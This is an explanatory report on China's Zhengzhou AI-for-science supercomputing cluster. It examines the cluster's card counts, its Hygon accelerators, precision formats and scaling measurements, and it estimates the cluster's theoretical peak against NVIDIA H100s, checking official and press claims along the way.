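# China's Zhengzhou AI-for-science cluster and its domestic chips

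## The cluster and the ideas needed to judge it

The Zhengzhou AI-for-science cluster is a supercomputer in Henan province, central China. It runs on Chinese-designed accelerator cards, which are processor boards that do many calculations in parallel. Many news reports call these cards "chips". The cluster began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with 30,000 cards and went into operation on 14 April with 60,000. CGTN, the English-language channel of Chinese state television, called it the country's largest computing infrastructure for scientific AI. By summer it had 100,000 cards and had been named Sugon 8000 (Dengfeng).

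Sugon (formally Dawning Information Industry), a supercomputer maker affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, builds the system, and Hygon, a Chinese chip company, designs the accelerators. The Ministry of Science and Technology, Henan province and Sugon built the site together.

Press reports sometimes confuse the first two roles. Chik, in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*, follows the state broadcaster CCTV in crediting the cards themselves to Sugon. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence because they ran a program on the machine. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* lists the card as the Hygon BW1000. Hygon calls its accelerators DCUs, short for Deep Computing Units. They resemble graphics processors (GPUs), and programmers program them through HIP, an interface much like the one NVIDIA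 provides for its GPUs.

### The network, the node and the older centre

The cluster is at the "core node" of the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed network that lets people in one city use computers in another. According to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), the science ministry guided the network's development, and university researchers, institutes and small companies can use it to reach large machines without building their own data centres. The network's public website is SCNet, whose *HPC Service* describes four layers. At the bottom, computing centres in various places connect their processors and storage over the internet. Above that, a platform layer hides the differences between the centres, a service layer adds functions such as billing, and the top layer contains the scientific applications.

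赵 (2026) reported in *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* that by the end of July the network had more than 3.5 million ordinary processor cores and 250,000 GPU cards. Those cards are a pool spread across different cities. A single tightly coupled simulation cannot sensibly run across the pool, because its processors have to exchange results many times a second and the distance between cities slows every exchange. The cards at Zhengzhou form a cluster because they share one fast local network, which Sugon calls scaleFabric.

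To run a job, a user registers, chooses a kind of processor, uploads a program with its data, and submits the job through the command line, a graphical page or a ready-made template. On systems that use Slurm, a common scheduling program for which SCNet publishes a guide, the job then waits in a queue until enough processors are free. SCNet's *Container Service* also lets users bring a whole software environment as one package or work in an interactive notebook. According to CGTN, users can also make requests in ordinary language, which the system breaks into tasks before it picks models and allocates processors.

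Computing time on the cluster is measured in card-hours. New users in July received 200 free card-hours (赵, 2026, *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*), enough to run one card for about eight days or the whole 100,000-card machine for about seven seconds.

The node is "core" because it also helps run the network. Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) lists national scheduling, operations and matching supply with demand among its functions. A figure for "the node" or "the platform" may therefore cover traffic that did not pass through the cluster.

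Zhengzhou also has an older supercomputer, Songshan, which is easy to confuse with the cluster. It belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, which is mainly the work of Zhengzhou University. The university's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021) records that the science ministry approved the centre's construction in April 2019. Xinhua's *New Chinese supercomputing center passes official appraisal* (2020) counts it as the country's seventh national centre, after those in cities such as Tianjin, Guangzhou and Wuxi.

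The centre has also put a weather-forecasting system into service on Chinese DCUs, according to *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (师 and 郭, 2026), a Henan Daily article. So the words "Zhengzhou" and "DCU" in a paper aren't enough to identify the new cluster. The authors' affiliations don't reliably identify it either, because four of the six people who did the BW1000 tests work at the older centre but ran their program on Sugon 8000, which they identify by name.

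### Number formats and precision

A computer stores a fixed number of digits for each value and rounds off the rest. The FP64 format, or double precision, holds about sixteen decimal digits. FP32 holds about seven, and BF16, which is common in AI, holds between two and three. INT8 holds only whole numbers from −128 to 127, which AI programs rescale to suit their data.

Short numbers are faster to work with because they need less memory and simpler circuits. Speed is usually measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations on such numbers per second. A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS, and an exaFLOPS is a million teraFLOPS. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the ratings of the processor in China's new Sunway supercomputer: 13.8 teraFLOPS in FP64 and 55.3 in FP16, another short format. The FP16 rating is four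 times the FP64 rating, and the ratio is nearly the same for Japan's Fugaku. A speed quoted without its format can therefore mislead by a factor of four on these machines, and by more on cards built mainly for AI.

Storing numbers with fewer digits causes errors that become noticeable in long simulations. For example, a particle that starts at position 100 and moves by 0.00001 at every step should be at 110 after a million steps.

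| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 100 | Position after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.000000000000014 | 110.000000 |
| FP32 | 0.0000076 | 107.63 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | 100 |

In FP32, the computer rounds each move to a multiple of the gap, so the particle advances by 0.0000076 instead of 0.00001. It loses almost a quarter of its motion at every step, and the errors add up because they are always in the same direction. In BF16, each move rounds to zero, so the particle stays where it is.

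Programmers can reduce rounding error by measuring positions from a nearby reference point, or by keeping running totals in FP64 and doing the rest in FP32. Many simulations therefore still need FP64, but only for some calculations. Most neural networks tolerate more error. A language model, for example, ranks possible next words, and a small error in each of billions of products seldom changes which word ranks first.

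### Peak speed, measured speed and scaling

A card's theoretical peak is its number of arithmetic units, times the operations each unit can finish per clock tick, times the ticks per second. A cluster's theoretical peak is that figure times the number of cards, so it can be calculated without running the cluster.

Real programs fall short of peak speed because arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Fan and colleagues list Hygon's BW1000 at 30 teraFLOPS in FP64, more than four times the 7 teraFLOPS they list for NVIDIA's V100, a card from 2017. When they ran the same version of a plasma-physics program on both, the gap was far smaller than those peak figures suggest. On the largest problem the BW1000 took 112 milliseconds per step and the V100 took 164; on the smallest the times were 50 and 52. The BW1000's memory delivers data only twice as fast as the V100's, which probably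 explains part of this. One program is not enough to rank two cards, and Fan and colleagues decline to read the times as a normalised speed-up.

With many cards a further loss appears, since they have to exchange data and wait for one another. There are two standard ways to measure it. In **strong scaling** the problem stays the same size and the number of cards $N$ grows. If $T_1$ is the time per step on one card and $T_N$ the time on $N$ cards, the efficiency is

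$$E_{\text{strong}}(N) = \frac{T_1}{N\,T_N}.$$

Fan and colleagues measured about 177 milliseconds on one card and 94 on four. The program ran 1.88 times as fast on four cards as on one, an efficiency of 47%. On eight cards the time rose to 187.7 milliseconds, longer than on one.

In **weak scaling** the problem grows along with the machine, so that each card keeps the same amount of work. A perfect system would then take the same time at any size, and the efficiency is simply

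$$E_{\text{weak}}(N) = \frac{T_1}{T_N}.$$

Here the time rose from about 45 milliseconds on one card to about 65 on four. Four cards did 2.72 times as much work as one card in the same time, an efficiency of roughly 68%.

Weak scaling is the easier test because the job grows with the machine, so the part that cannot be divided among the cards can become a negligible share of the work. If just one thousandth of a fixed job cannot be divided, 60,000 cards will finish it at most about 980 times as fast as one card, an efficiency below 2%. A claim of "90% efficiency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of scaling it refers to and how many cards the baseline used. Many large runs use several hundred or several thousand cards as the baseline, and the percentage then leaves out whatever those cards already lose to communication.

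### AI for science

AI for science (AI4S) is the use of trained models in research, often alongside conventional simulation. Learned force models are a good example. Suppose a chemist wants to know how ions move through a solid battery material. The basic method, molecular dynamics, is to calculate the force on every atom, move each atom a tiny distance accordingly, and repeat, often millions of times. The forces come from the behaviour of electrons, and calculating them accurately with quantum mechanics takes so much computation that it is far more practical for a few hundred atoms than for a few million.

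A neural network can take over that step. Researchers first run quantum calculations on many small arrangements of atoms and record the energy and forces in each. They then train the network to predict the energy $E$ from the atoms' positions. The force on atom $i$ is the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position, $F_i = -\partial E/\partial X_i$, and training adjusts the network until both its energies and its forces match the recorded values. Each prediction uses an atom's neighbours within a fixed radius, so doubling the number of atoms about doubles the computation. Researchers can therefore use the trained network to simulate systems much larger than those in its training data.

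Training has itself become a supercomputing problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained a model with 11.5 billion parameters on 473 million arrangements of atoms, covering molecules, crystals and catalysts. Because a force is already a derivative of energy, correcting the forces requires differentiating a second time, which doubles both the computation and the memory. The training ran on 45,000 GPU-like accelerators at about one exaFLOPS in FP32, which was 35.5% of the theoretical peak, while scaling efficiency stayed above 90%. Scaling can be efficient even when each accelerator spends most of its time waiting for its own memory, because scaling efficiency measures only how much performance is lost as accelerators are added.

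The precision needed changes from stage to stage. Quantum calculations of this kind normally run in FP64. Zhou and colleagues insist on FP32 for the network because the simulation it drives would otherwise become unstable, though they note that language models routinely use FP16 or FP8. The simulation may return to FP64 for its running totals. A language model that plans the work or reads the results can use the shortest formats.

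Sun Wei, an engineer at the node, told 师 and 郭 that institutions have usually kept supercomputers and AI computers apart, and that combining them spares researchers from moving data and switching environments between the two. A promotional article, 中华网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), lists support for every format from FP64 to INT8.

The argument for a combined card is good when the stages alternate. A simulation may reach an arrangement of atoms that the network wasn't trained on, and the researchers then need a new quantum calculation and more training before they can continue. If a group trains a model once and runs simulations with it for six months, two separate machines and one file transfer would work about as well. A combined card also has a drawback, since its FP64 circuits go unused while it runs a language model.

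Seven kinds of evidence bear on the machine at Zhengzhou, and they suit different questions:

- Official announcements: when did it open, and how many cards do its builders count?
- Published specifications: how fast could it run at the very most?
- Company, licensing and trade records: where do the chips and their designs come from?
- Ranked benchmarks: how does it compare with other machines on the same test?
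- Tests by researchers who ported their own programs: what speed does an ordinary user get?
- Large scientific runs: can one program make good use of tens of thousands of cards, and did anyone learn something new from it?
- Records of use: who runs jobs on it, and for what?

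## Official announcements from 2023 to October 2026

The science ministry started the National Supercomputing Internet project in April 2023, and work on the Zhengzhou node began that October, though these two dates are less well documented than the later ones. The network opened to users in April 2024. *China Launches National Supercomputing Network* (2024), a news item that the Brazilian computing laboratory LNCC reposted that month, lists more than 200 service providers and over 3,200 products at launch.

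According to *首个全国产十万卡AI超集群落地！对话中科曙光高级副总裁李斌* (2026), an interview by the Chinese technology news site 智东西, Sugon finished developing the machine in 2024, completed construction in 2025, and brought the cards into service in three stages during 2026.

| Date | Event | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The science ministry starts the network project | |
| October 2023 | Construction of the Zhengzhou node begins | |
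| April 2024 | The network opens to users | |
| 18 December 2025 | Sugon shows its scaleX system in Kunshan, near Shanghai | 10,240 |
| 5 February 2026 | The node begins trial operation | over 30,000 |
| 14 April 2026 | The cluster goes into operation | 60,000 |
| June 2026 | Sugon completes the deployment | 100,000 |
| 9 July 2026 | Henan's governor and Sugon's chairman formally open the node | over 100,000 |
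| 10 July 2026 | Sugon inaugurates Sugon 8000 and announces a second system | 100,000 |
| 18 October 2026 | CCTV reports on the hardware at a national supercomputing conference | over 100,000 |

The forerunner of the Zhengzhou cluster was the scaleX system shown in December 2025. 李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*, described it as the first Chinese-made 10,000-card cluster shown publicly as working hardware. Two months later, 杨 (2026), in the Science and Technology Daily article *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁*, identified the cluster at the Zhengzhou node as a scaleX system with more than 30,000 cards.

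### Where the April reports came from

Most of the April coverage goes back to one broadcast. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) credits China Media Group, the state company that runs both CCTV and CGTN. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published the same text on its website. Chik also relied on CCTV for the card counts. The outlets' agreement on 60,000 cards adds little evidence because they are repeating one another.

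China Daily took its story from Sugon two days after the launch and included details missing from the Xinhua text, such as six types of "self-developed core chips". A third account comes from Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months*, a Malaysian reprint of Chik's full article, shows that Chik took the scientific results from Beijing Daily, as well as the statement that Chinese developers had produced the whole cluster, from chips to software. In practice only Sugon and its government partners could count the cards, so all three accounts probably originated with them.

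The phrase "no US chips" is the South China Morning Post's and appears only in the headline of Chik's article. The text describes the accelerator cards as "domestically made", which is a narrower claim because "no US chips" covers every chip in the machine, including its ordinary processors, network switches and memory.

Sugon's own claims mostly support the headline. Li Bin, a senior vice-president, said in July that six domestic chips supported the whole system. But the April reports don't identify who made the memory or which factory produced the accelerators. A Chinese chip can also rely on foreign companies for part of its design or for the machines that etched it. The headline is a reasonable guess about what is on the boards, but the reporting under it doesn't fully support it.

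### "In operation" in April, "formally opened" in July

The April and July reports describe different events. In April, the cluster entered operation, with its second batch of cards available for work. In July, the governor and Sugon's chairman opened the node as a whole, which also has a role in running the national network. Sugon inaugurated the finished machine the next day.

Outsiders had some access from the start. 杨 reported a rush of applications to test the system during the February trial, and on 10 February the node hosted the launch of a joint programme to train large Chinese models on it. SCNet advertised the trial in a banner on its public website. The July opening added promotions for individual users. 赵 reported that, besides the free card-hours for new users, they could earn 20 more by completing a research profile and another 20 for each friend they recruited.

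The cluster was running in April, before its general opening, at three-fifths of its eventual size. Neither China Daily nor the Xinhua text mentioned that 40,000 cards were still to be added, so both made the April stage look like the end of the project.

### How the count doubled in ten weeks

The cluster grew from 30,000 cards to 60,000 in 68 days. A data centre of this size normally takes far longer, mainly because of the building, electricity supply and cooling. Sugon had completed the construction work in 2025, so the work left for 2026 was probably little more than installing, connecting and testing the cards.

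The design also helped, because Sugon builds scaleX from cabinets that hold 640 cards each. 李 reported that scaleX's network could extend past 100,000 cards. If Zhengzhou uses the same cabinets, 30,000 cards would fill about 47 of them, and the doubling would have required one new cabinet every day and a half. That pace is quick but believable, and there is a precedent in the United States. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 NVIDIA processors and reported adding another 100,000 in 92 days.

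The pace in Zhengzhou is therefore a poor guide to how fast China can make accelerators. The dates show when Sugon switched cards on, and a company with enough cards in stock can double a cluster very quickly. Factories may have produced the April batch over many months.

Li told 智东西 that going from 10,000 cards to 100,000 took more than multiplying the hardware by ten, since one weak component can slow the whole system and more parts mean more failures. Li said in China Securities Journal's *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026) that no large AI model could yet run on all 100,000 cards, and that even with that many cards a model's performance would be hard to raise. Chinese AI companies had completed training runs there on about 10,000 cards.

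*首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), reported in July that the machine reached full load in its first week. Li's remark suggests that many separate jobs filled it, at least on the AI side. Most shared supercomputers work this way, and it is a good use of one. But a full machine is weaker evidence of good engineering than a single program that runs efficiently on every card.

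### The July announcements and the count of 100,000

On 10 July Sugon inaugurated the machine at a conference of the Guanghe Organization, an industry alliance around Hygon's chips. 中华网 carried the promotional text on its commercial news feed at 10:33. *国内首个十万卡AI算力集群“登峰”来了* (赵, 2026) and *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) followed with nearly the same wording, the first in China Science Daily at 16:34 and the second in Science and Technology Daily at 17:46. Both newspapers belong to the state's scientific press, but their articles are too close to the promotional text to count as independent confirmation.

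The China Securities Journal reported seeing, through a glass wall, rings of cabinets in which the chips sat in clear, boiling coolant. The journalists Shi (师) and Guo (郭) entered the machine room on 16 July and saw the same bubbles. These visits leave no serious doubt that a very large computer is running there, but they can't confirm that it has 100,000 cards, because visitors can't count that many by looking.

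The national planning agency used a lower figure. On 31 July, 赵 reported, its spokesperson said that "tens of thousands" of domestic AI chips were running stably at the node. The Chinese expression, 数万, normally means several tens of thousands and is not the usual way to refer to 100,000. The agency may have used an older briefing or counted only the cards in use. In September, 赵's *国家超算互联网核心节点，央视《超级工程》开播* (2026), about a four-part CCTV documentary on the machine, again gave a figure of more than 100,000 cards. This figure is likely to be right, since Sugon, which built the machine, has repeated it in public alongside its government partners. However, the evidence for the number of cards depends more on Sugon's own statements than the evidence that the machine exists.

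Minor figures have also changed. People's Daily reported in July that workers had assembled the structure to a precision of under 0.05 millimetres. In September the figure was 0.2 millimetres. The difference is unimportant in itself, but it suggests that nobody checks the promotional numbers against one another.

The Sugon 8000's debut has been reported twice. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) cites a CCTV report of 18 October that the physical system had made its debut at the national conference on high-performance computing. The photograph above the article, however, shows visitors at a Sugon 8000 exhibition in Shanghai on 20 July. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) had already described that exhibition, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, as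 the machine's first public showing. The news in October was the ten research applications that Sugon presented at the high-performance computing conference, and no construction milestone has followed.

### "Largest", "most powerful" and "only"

The superlatives come in several versions, and each one depends on what the speaker compares the machine with.

The narrowest and safest claim is that the node was the largest single pool of domestic AI computing on the national network since the network opened, as 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) and Global Times both reported. The comparison leaves out every machine that isn't on the network, including Chinese technology companies' private clusters. Since the whole network had about 250,000 GPU cards, a site with 100,000 could easily be the largest.

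In April, China Daily called the cluster the largest in China "dedicated specifically" to AI for science. This is probably true, because few large machines are used only for that. But the Zhengzhou cluster isn't really dedicated to science either, since Sugon also offers it for training commercial language models and answering their users' requests. Because it does this general AI work, it is odd to leave general AI clusters out of the comparison.

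Chik's article includes a stronger claim from CCTV, that the node had become the country's "most powerful scientific intelligent computing infrastructure". If "intelligent" limits the comparison to AI, no public ranking can confirm or refute the claim. If the claim includes conventional scientific computing, the cluster can be compared with LineShine, another Chinese machine. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine sustained 2.198 exaFLOPS in FP64 on the list published in June. Fan and colleagues list the BW1000 at 30 teraFLOPS, which gives 60,000 cards a theoretical maximum of 1.8 exaFLOPS. The April cluster was therefore less powerful for conventional double-precision simulation than LineShine, which led the list two months later.

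At the time of the February trial, Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national engineering centre that Sugon's chairman heads, told 杨 that the node alone had a fifth to a quarter as much computing power as all of China in 2025. Sugon rates 10,240 scaleX cards at just over 5 exaFLOPS, so 30,000 cards would supply about 15 exaFLOPS and the full machine about 50. China's industry ministry had counted nearly 800 exaFLOPS of AI computing in the country by mid-2025. Cao's comparison could only be right for a much narrower total, and 杨's article doesn't give one.

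Henan Daily reported on 20 July, in an article by 师 and 郭 that quoted and cited no one for the claim, that Zhengzhou has the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards. This is false. Colossus reached that size in 2024, and NVIDIA, which supplied its network, described it that October as one cluster of 100,000 processors. In the same month, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its next models on more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s in a single cluster. Both were running well before Sugon showed even its 10,240-card system.

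Sun Wei, the engineer whom 师 and 郭 interviewed, was more careful, calling the management of 100,000 cards in one network "globally leading", which does not rule out similar systems elsewhere. Ten days earlier, Henan Daily's *超算，如何改变普通人的生活* (2026), a commentary in the same newspaper, had claimed only that the node was the first of its kind in China. Liu Xi, a securities analyst, told the China Securities Journal that the machine put China's ability to build such clusters on a par with advanced levels abroad, which implies that comparable clusters exist in other countries.

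The word "only" may well be accurate with added conditions, such as that all the accelerators are Chinese and that the cards handle both FP64 simulation and AI. The claim would then be close to Sugon's 10 July announcement of China's first 100,000-card cluster built entirely from domestic technology, which is a considerable achievement even without the word "only".

### The second system

At the July conference, Sugon also announced a second 100,000-card system, which it will develop with Beijing's AI for Science Institute. 陈 and 赵 both reported that the partners had "launched" its development and construction, but Li's answers to 智东西 suggest the project is at an early stage. Li said the system would "perhaps" concentrate more on AI for science, and that Sugon hoped to discuss future algorithms with leading scientists in the field before refining the design.

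The partners have not announced a site, completion date or type of card. Until they do, the second system is best understood as an agreement to build a machine. The plan is credible because Sugon has just built a machine of the same size. It also fits Li's account of the first machine's limits, because a designer who knows which algorithms scientists will run can decide how to divide each card between FP64 and the shorter formats.

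### Cost, power, cards and speed

Sugon and its partners have published dates and card counts but few other basic facts, and they have not disclosed a price. Yang Lin, an analyst at the brokerage Guotai Haitong, told the China Securities Journal that networks, cooling, power equipment and cabinets now cost more than the processors in clusters of this size. If that is true in Zhengzhou, the cards account for less than half of the cluster's total cost.

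The announcements also omit total power consumption. Sugon gives the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches the computers, which is 1.04. A low ratio means that cooling wastes little power, but a ten-megawatt site and a hundred-megawatt site can have the same ratio.

The July reports name Hygon as a supplier but don't identify the card. Chen refers to "Hygon and other domestic chips", and Kuai Keji (快科技) noted that the scaleX design lets an operator mix accelerators from several Chinese makers. Fan and colleagues tested the BW1000 on at most eight cards, and the announcements alone don't show that the other cards are the same model.

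The announcements give no measured speed for the whole machine. Henan television's *六网织未来* (2026) equates its peak computing power with 200 years of continuous calculation by all of humanity. If this refers to one second of the machine's time, and 8.2 billion people each do one calculation per second, the result is about 52 exaFLOPS, close to the 50 that follow from Sugon's rating for scaleX. The comparison therefore appears to be based on a theoretical peak. It must refer to one of the lower-precision formats used for AI, because 100,000 BW1000s would reach only 3 exaFLOPS in FP64.

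## Published specifications and theoretical peak

Sugon's announcements don't give the cluster's FP64 speed, so any estimate has to start with a single card. Fan and colleagues list the Hygon BW1000 with an FP64 peak of 30 teraFLOPS, 64 gigabytes of memory, and a memory bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the card's memory and its arithmetic units.

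Many programs reach the bandwidth limit long before the arithmetic limit. An FP64 number takes eight bytes, so each second the card can fetch at most 225 billion numbers, while its arithmetic units can do 30 trillion operations. To run at peak speed, a program has to do about 133 operations on every number it fetches.

When adding two long lists of numbers, the card reads two numbers and writes one for each addition. This moves 24 bytes, so the card can finish at most 75 billion additions per second, or 0.25% of its peak. Multiplying two large matrices comes much closer to the peak because the program can reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, or about 670 operations per number. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so they tend to come closer to a card's peak than most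 simulations do.

### Gaps and conflicts in the card data

Fan and colleagues give no FP32, BF16 or power figures for the BW1000. Sugon's July announcement, as 陈 reported it, gives no speed for any number format.

More figures are available for an older Hygon card, the K100 AI, but they conflict. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image-generating model trained on 224 of these cards, lists each card at 196 teraFLOPS in FP16 and BF16, with 64 gigabytes of HBM3 memory and 896 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects public figures for the K100 and K100 AI, including 192 teraFLOPS in FP16, a bandwidth of either 896 or 1,200 gigabytes per second, and a power draw of 300 to 350 watts.

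The published speed figures differ by only 2%, which hardly matters. The bandwidth figures differ by a third, though some of that gap may come from confusion between two cards with nearly the same name. The listed memory type, HBM3, is also doubtful. Each HBM3 stack supplies about 800 gigabytes per second, and 64 gigabytes would normally take at least three stacks, so a card with that much HBM3 should have more than twice the bandwidth that the JuZhou report gives.

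The BW1000 figures come from people who ran a program on the card but probably copied its theoretical peak from Hygon's documentation.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of rating AI cards, one calculated from data sheets and one adjusted to observed performance. The two ratings differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the researchers are promoting their own unit for measuring computing power, and outsiders can't reproduce the adjusted ratings from the data sheets. Still, a data sheet is a poor guide to which of two cards will finish a job first.

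| | Hygon BW1000 | Hygon K100 AI | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, teraFLOPS | 30 | no figure | 34, or 67 on its matrix units |
| BF16, teraFLOPS | no figure | about 196 | 989 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.8 | 0.9 or 1.2 | 3.35 |
| Power, watts | no figure | 300–350 | up to 700 |

The BW1000's peak FP64 throughput is close to that of the H100, a card from 2022, if the H100's matrix units aren't used. The BW1000's memory bandwidth is about half the H100's.

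### Nodes and the network between them

In the tests by Fan and colleagues, jobs on up to four cards ran on one node (a single server), and jobs on eight cards used two. If every server in Zhengzhou has four cards, the cluster had 15,000 nodes in April and has 25,000 now. The plasma program slowed down when it went from four cards to eight, which was also when it first used the network between servers.

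That network, scaleFabric, relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA). When a program on an ordinary server sends data, it passes the data to the operating system, which copies it into a buffer, cuts it into packets and sends them to the network adapter. At the other end, the adapter interrupts the processor, and the operating system copies the data into its own buffer and then into the receiving program's memory. Each step takes time, and a simulation may exchange data thousands of times a minute.

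With RDMA, the two programs first register an area of memory with their adapters and exchange its address and an access key. One adapter then reads the data from memory and the other writes it directly where the receiving program needs it, while both processors continue other work. A small message can then arrive in a microsecond or two instead of tens of microseconds. In the best arrangement, the adapters can also access the accelerators' memory directly, so the data bypasses the server's main memory too. Fan and colleagues mention improving this kind of exchange as future work.

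陈 describes scaleFabric as an InfiniBand-like network with "native" RDMA. InfiniBand is common in supercomputers, and NVIDIA is its main supplier. InfiniBand's original design included RDMA, whereas Ethernet, the usual network in offices and data centres, got it later as an extension.

师 and 郭 reported that Sugon spent three years developing scaleFabric, that it matches leading international products, and that traditional Ethernet can't cope with 100,000 cards. The claim about Ethernet holds only for ordinary Ethernet, since xAI's Colossus connected 100,000 NVIDIA processors with an Ethernet network that NVIDIA had adapted for RDMA. scaleFabric may match leading international products, but neither newspaper article gives its speed or latency, so readers can't check.

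Any such network is much slower than a card's own memory. ORISE, an older Chinese supercomputer with Hygon cards, has a network that carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. The BW1000's memory is 72 times as fast. Even if scaleFabric were four times as fast as ORISE's network, the BW1000's memory would still be 18 times as fast as scaleFabric. Programmers who want to use many nodes therefore try to make each card do as much work as possible between data exchanges.

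### Storage and cooling

The storage system, ParaStor, spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read or write different parts of it at once. ParaStor supplies training data and saves the state of long jobs so they can resume after a fault. 陈 mentions its high place in a storage ranking but not its capacity or speed at Zhengzhou.

The servers are in tanks of a fluorinated liquid that boils at 50°C, according to 师 and 郭. When the liquid touches a hot chip it boils, absorbing a lot of heat without getting hotter. The vapour rises, condenses on a cooler surface and drips back down. Water from nearby Beilong Lake carries the heat away through a heat exchanger.

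Lake water can condense the vapour because the boiling point is 50°C and the lake stays well below that, even in summer. The site therefore shouldn't need refrigeration, and 陈 reports "natural cooling" all year round. Refrigeration is usually the largest overhead, so this also makes Sugon's figure of 1.04 for the ratio of total power to computing power believable.

Henan Daily reported that the temperature of the returning water varies by no more than one degree either way. This more likely means that the return temperature is steady than that the water warms by only one degree. At 350 watts each, 100,000 cards would produce 35 megawatts of heat, and removing it with a one-degree rise would take more than eight cubic metres of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every five minutes.

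陈 reported that one cabinet can support a power density in the megawatt range. With 640 cards to a cabinet, as in Sugon's scaleX system, a megawatt comes to about 1,560 watts per card, including each card's share of the processors and network equipment. That is more than twice an H100's maximum power, so a megawatt is probably the most the cooling can handle, not a cabinet's normal power use. The full machine would then draw between 35 and 156 megawatts, which rules out a ten-megawatt site unless the BW1000 uses far less power than its predecessor.

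### The FP64 peak

If every card is a BW1000, the cluster's FP64 peak was 1.8 exaFLOPS in April and is 3.0 exaFLOPS at its finished size of 100,000 cards. For comparison, Yang Chao of Hygon said in *软硬协同*, an August 2025 talk to particle physicists, that computing centres with Hygon cards in more than ten Chinese cities had a combined FP64 speed of 2 exaFLOPS.

### The AI peak and the comparison with H100s

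The AI peak is harder to estimate because Hygon's BW1000 has no published BF16 figure. The best substitute is Sugon's rating of just over 5 exaFLOPS for the 10,240-card scaleX, or about 488 teraFLOPS per card. At that rate, 60,000 cards would reach about 29 exaFLOPS and 100,000 about 49.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) shows how to work out the corresponding figure for an H100. The chip has 132 processor blocks, and each can do 4,096 operations per clock tick in FP16, which runs at the same speed as BF16:

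$$132 \times 4{,}096 \times 1.83 \times 10^{9} \text{ ticks per second} = 989 \text{ teraFLOPS}$$

Much of the H100 can run at 1.98 GHz, but its matrix units reach only 1.83 GHz in lower-precision formats. Using the faster clock to calculate their theoretical peak in those formats would overstate it by 8%.

On these figures, the April cluster matched about 29,600 H100s in theoretical AI speed, and the full machine matches about 49,400. The comparison depends on two assumptions.

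The more important uncertainty is the number format. Sugon's rating must be for a short format, but that could be BF16 or an eight-bit format that runs twice as fast. The rating could also be for "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. Some chips process these twice as fast, and manufacturers often quote the doubled speed, although most training runs can't use it. The H100's 989 teraFLOPS is the ordinary, "dense" figure. If Sugon's rating is for an eight-bit format or for sparse matrices, the Zhengzhou estimates fall by half.

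The other assumption is that scaleX and the Zhengzhou cluster use the same card. Since scaleX can take accelerators from several makers, the December 2025 demonstration may have used a different card. The K100 AI is a cautious lower bound, because a newer card at Sugon's flagship site is unlikely to be slower.

| Assumption | BF16 per card, teraFLOPS | 60,000 cards, exaFLOPS | Equivalent in H100s |
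|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon's rating is dense BF16 | 488 | 29.3 | 29,600 |
| The rating is for an eight-bit format or sparse matrices | 244 | 14.6 | 14,800 |
| The cards are no faster than a K100 AI | 196 | 11.8 | 11,900 |

The dense BF16 reading looks the most likely. It would make the BW1000 sixteen times as fast in BF16 as in FP64, close to the ratio of about fifteen for the H100's matrix units. It would also make the BW1000 two and a half times as fast as the K100 AI, a normal generational improvement. The estimate could still be off by a factor of two, and newspapers that compare the machine to "30,000 H100s" should mention that uncertainty.

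A formula in Yang Chao's talk turns these speeds into training times. Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of one. With $P$ parameters, $D$ tokens and $n$ cards that each sustain $X$ operations per second, the time is

$$t \approx \frac{6PD}{nX}.$$

Yang Chao applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training would take 25.4 days on 1,024 NVIDIA A100s running at 45% of their peak, and about 40 hours on 10,000 Zhengzhou cards running at 45% of their peak of 488 teraFLOPS each.

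A more demanding example is the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same 10,000 cards would need about 200 days to train it. Real programs lose some efficiency when spread over more cards, but without that loss all 60,000 would need 33 days.

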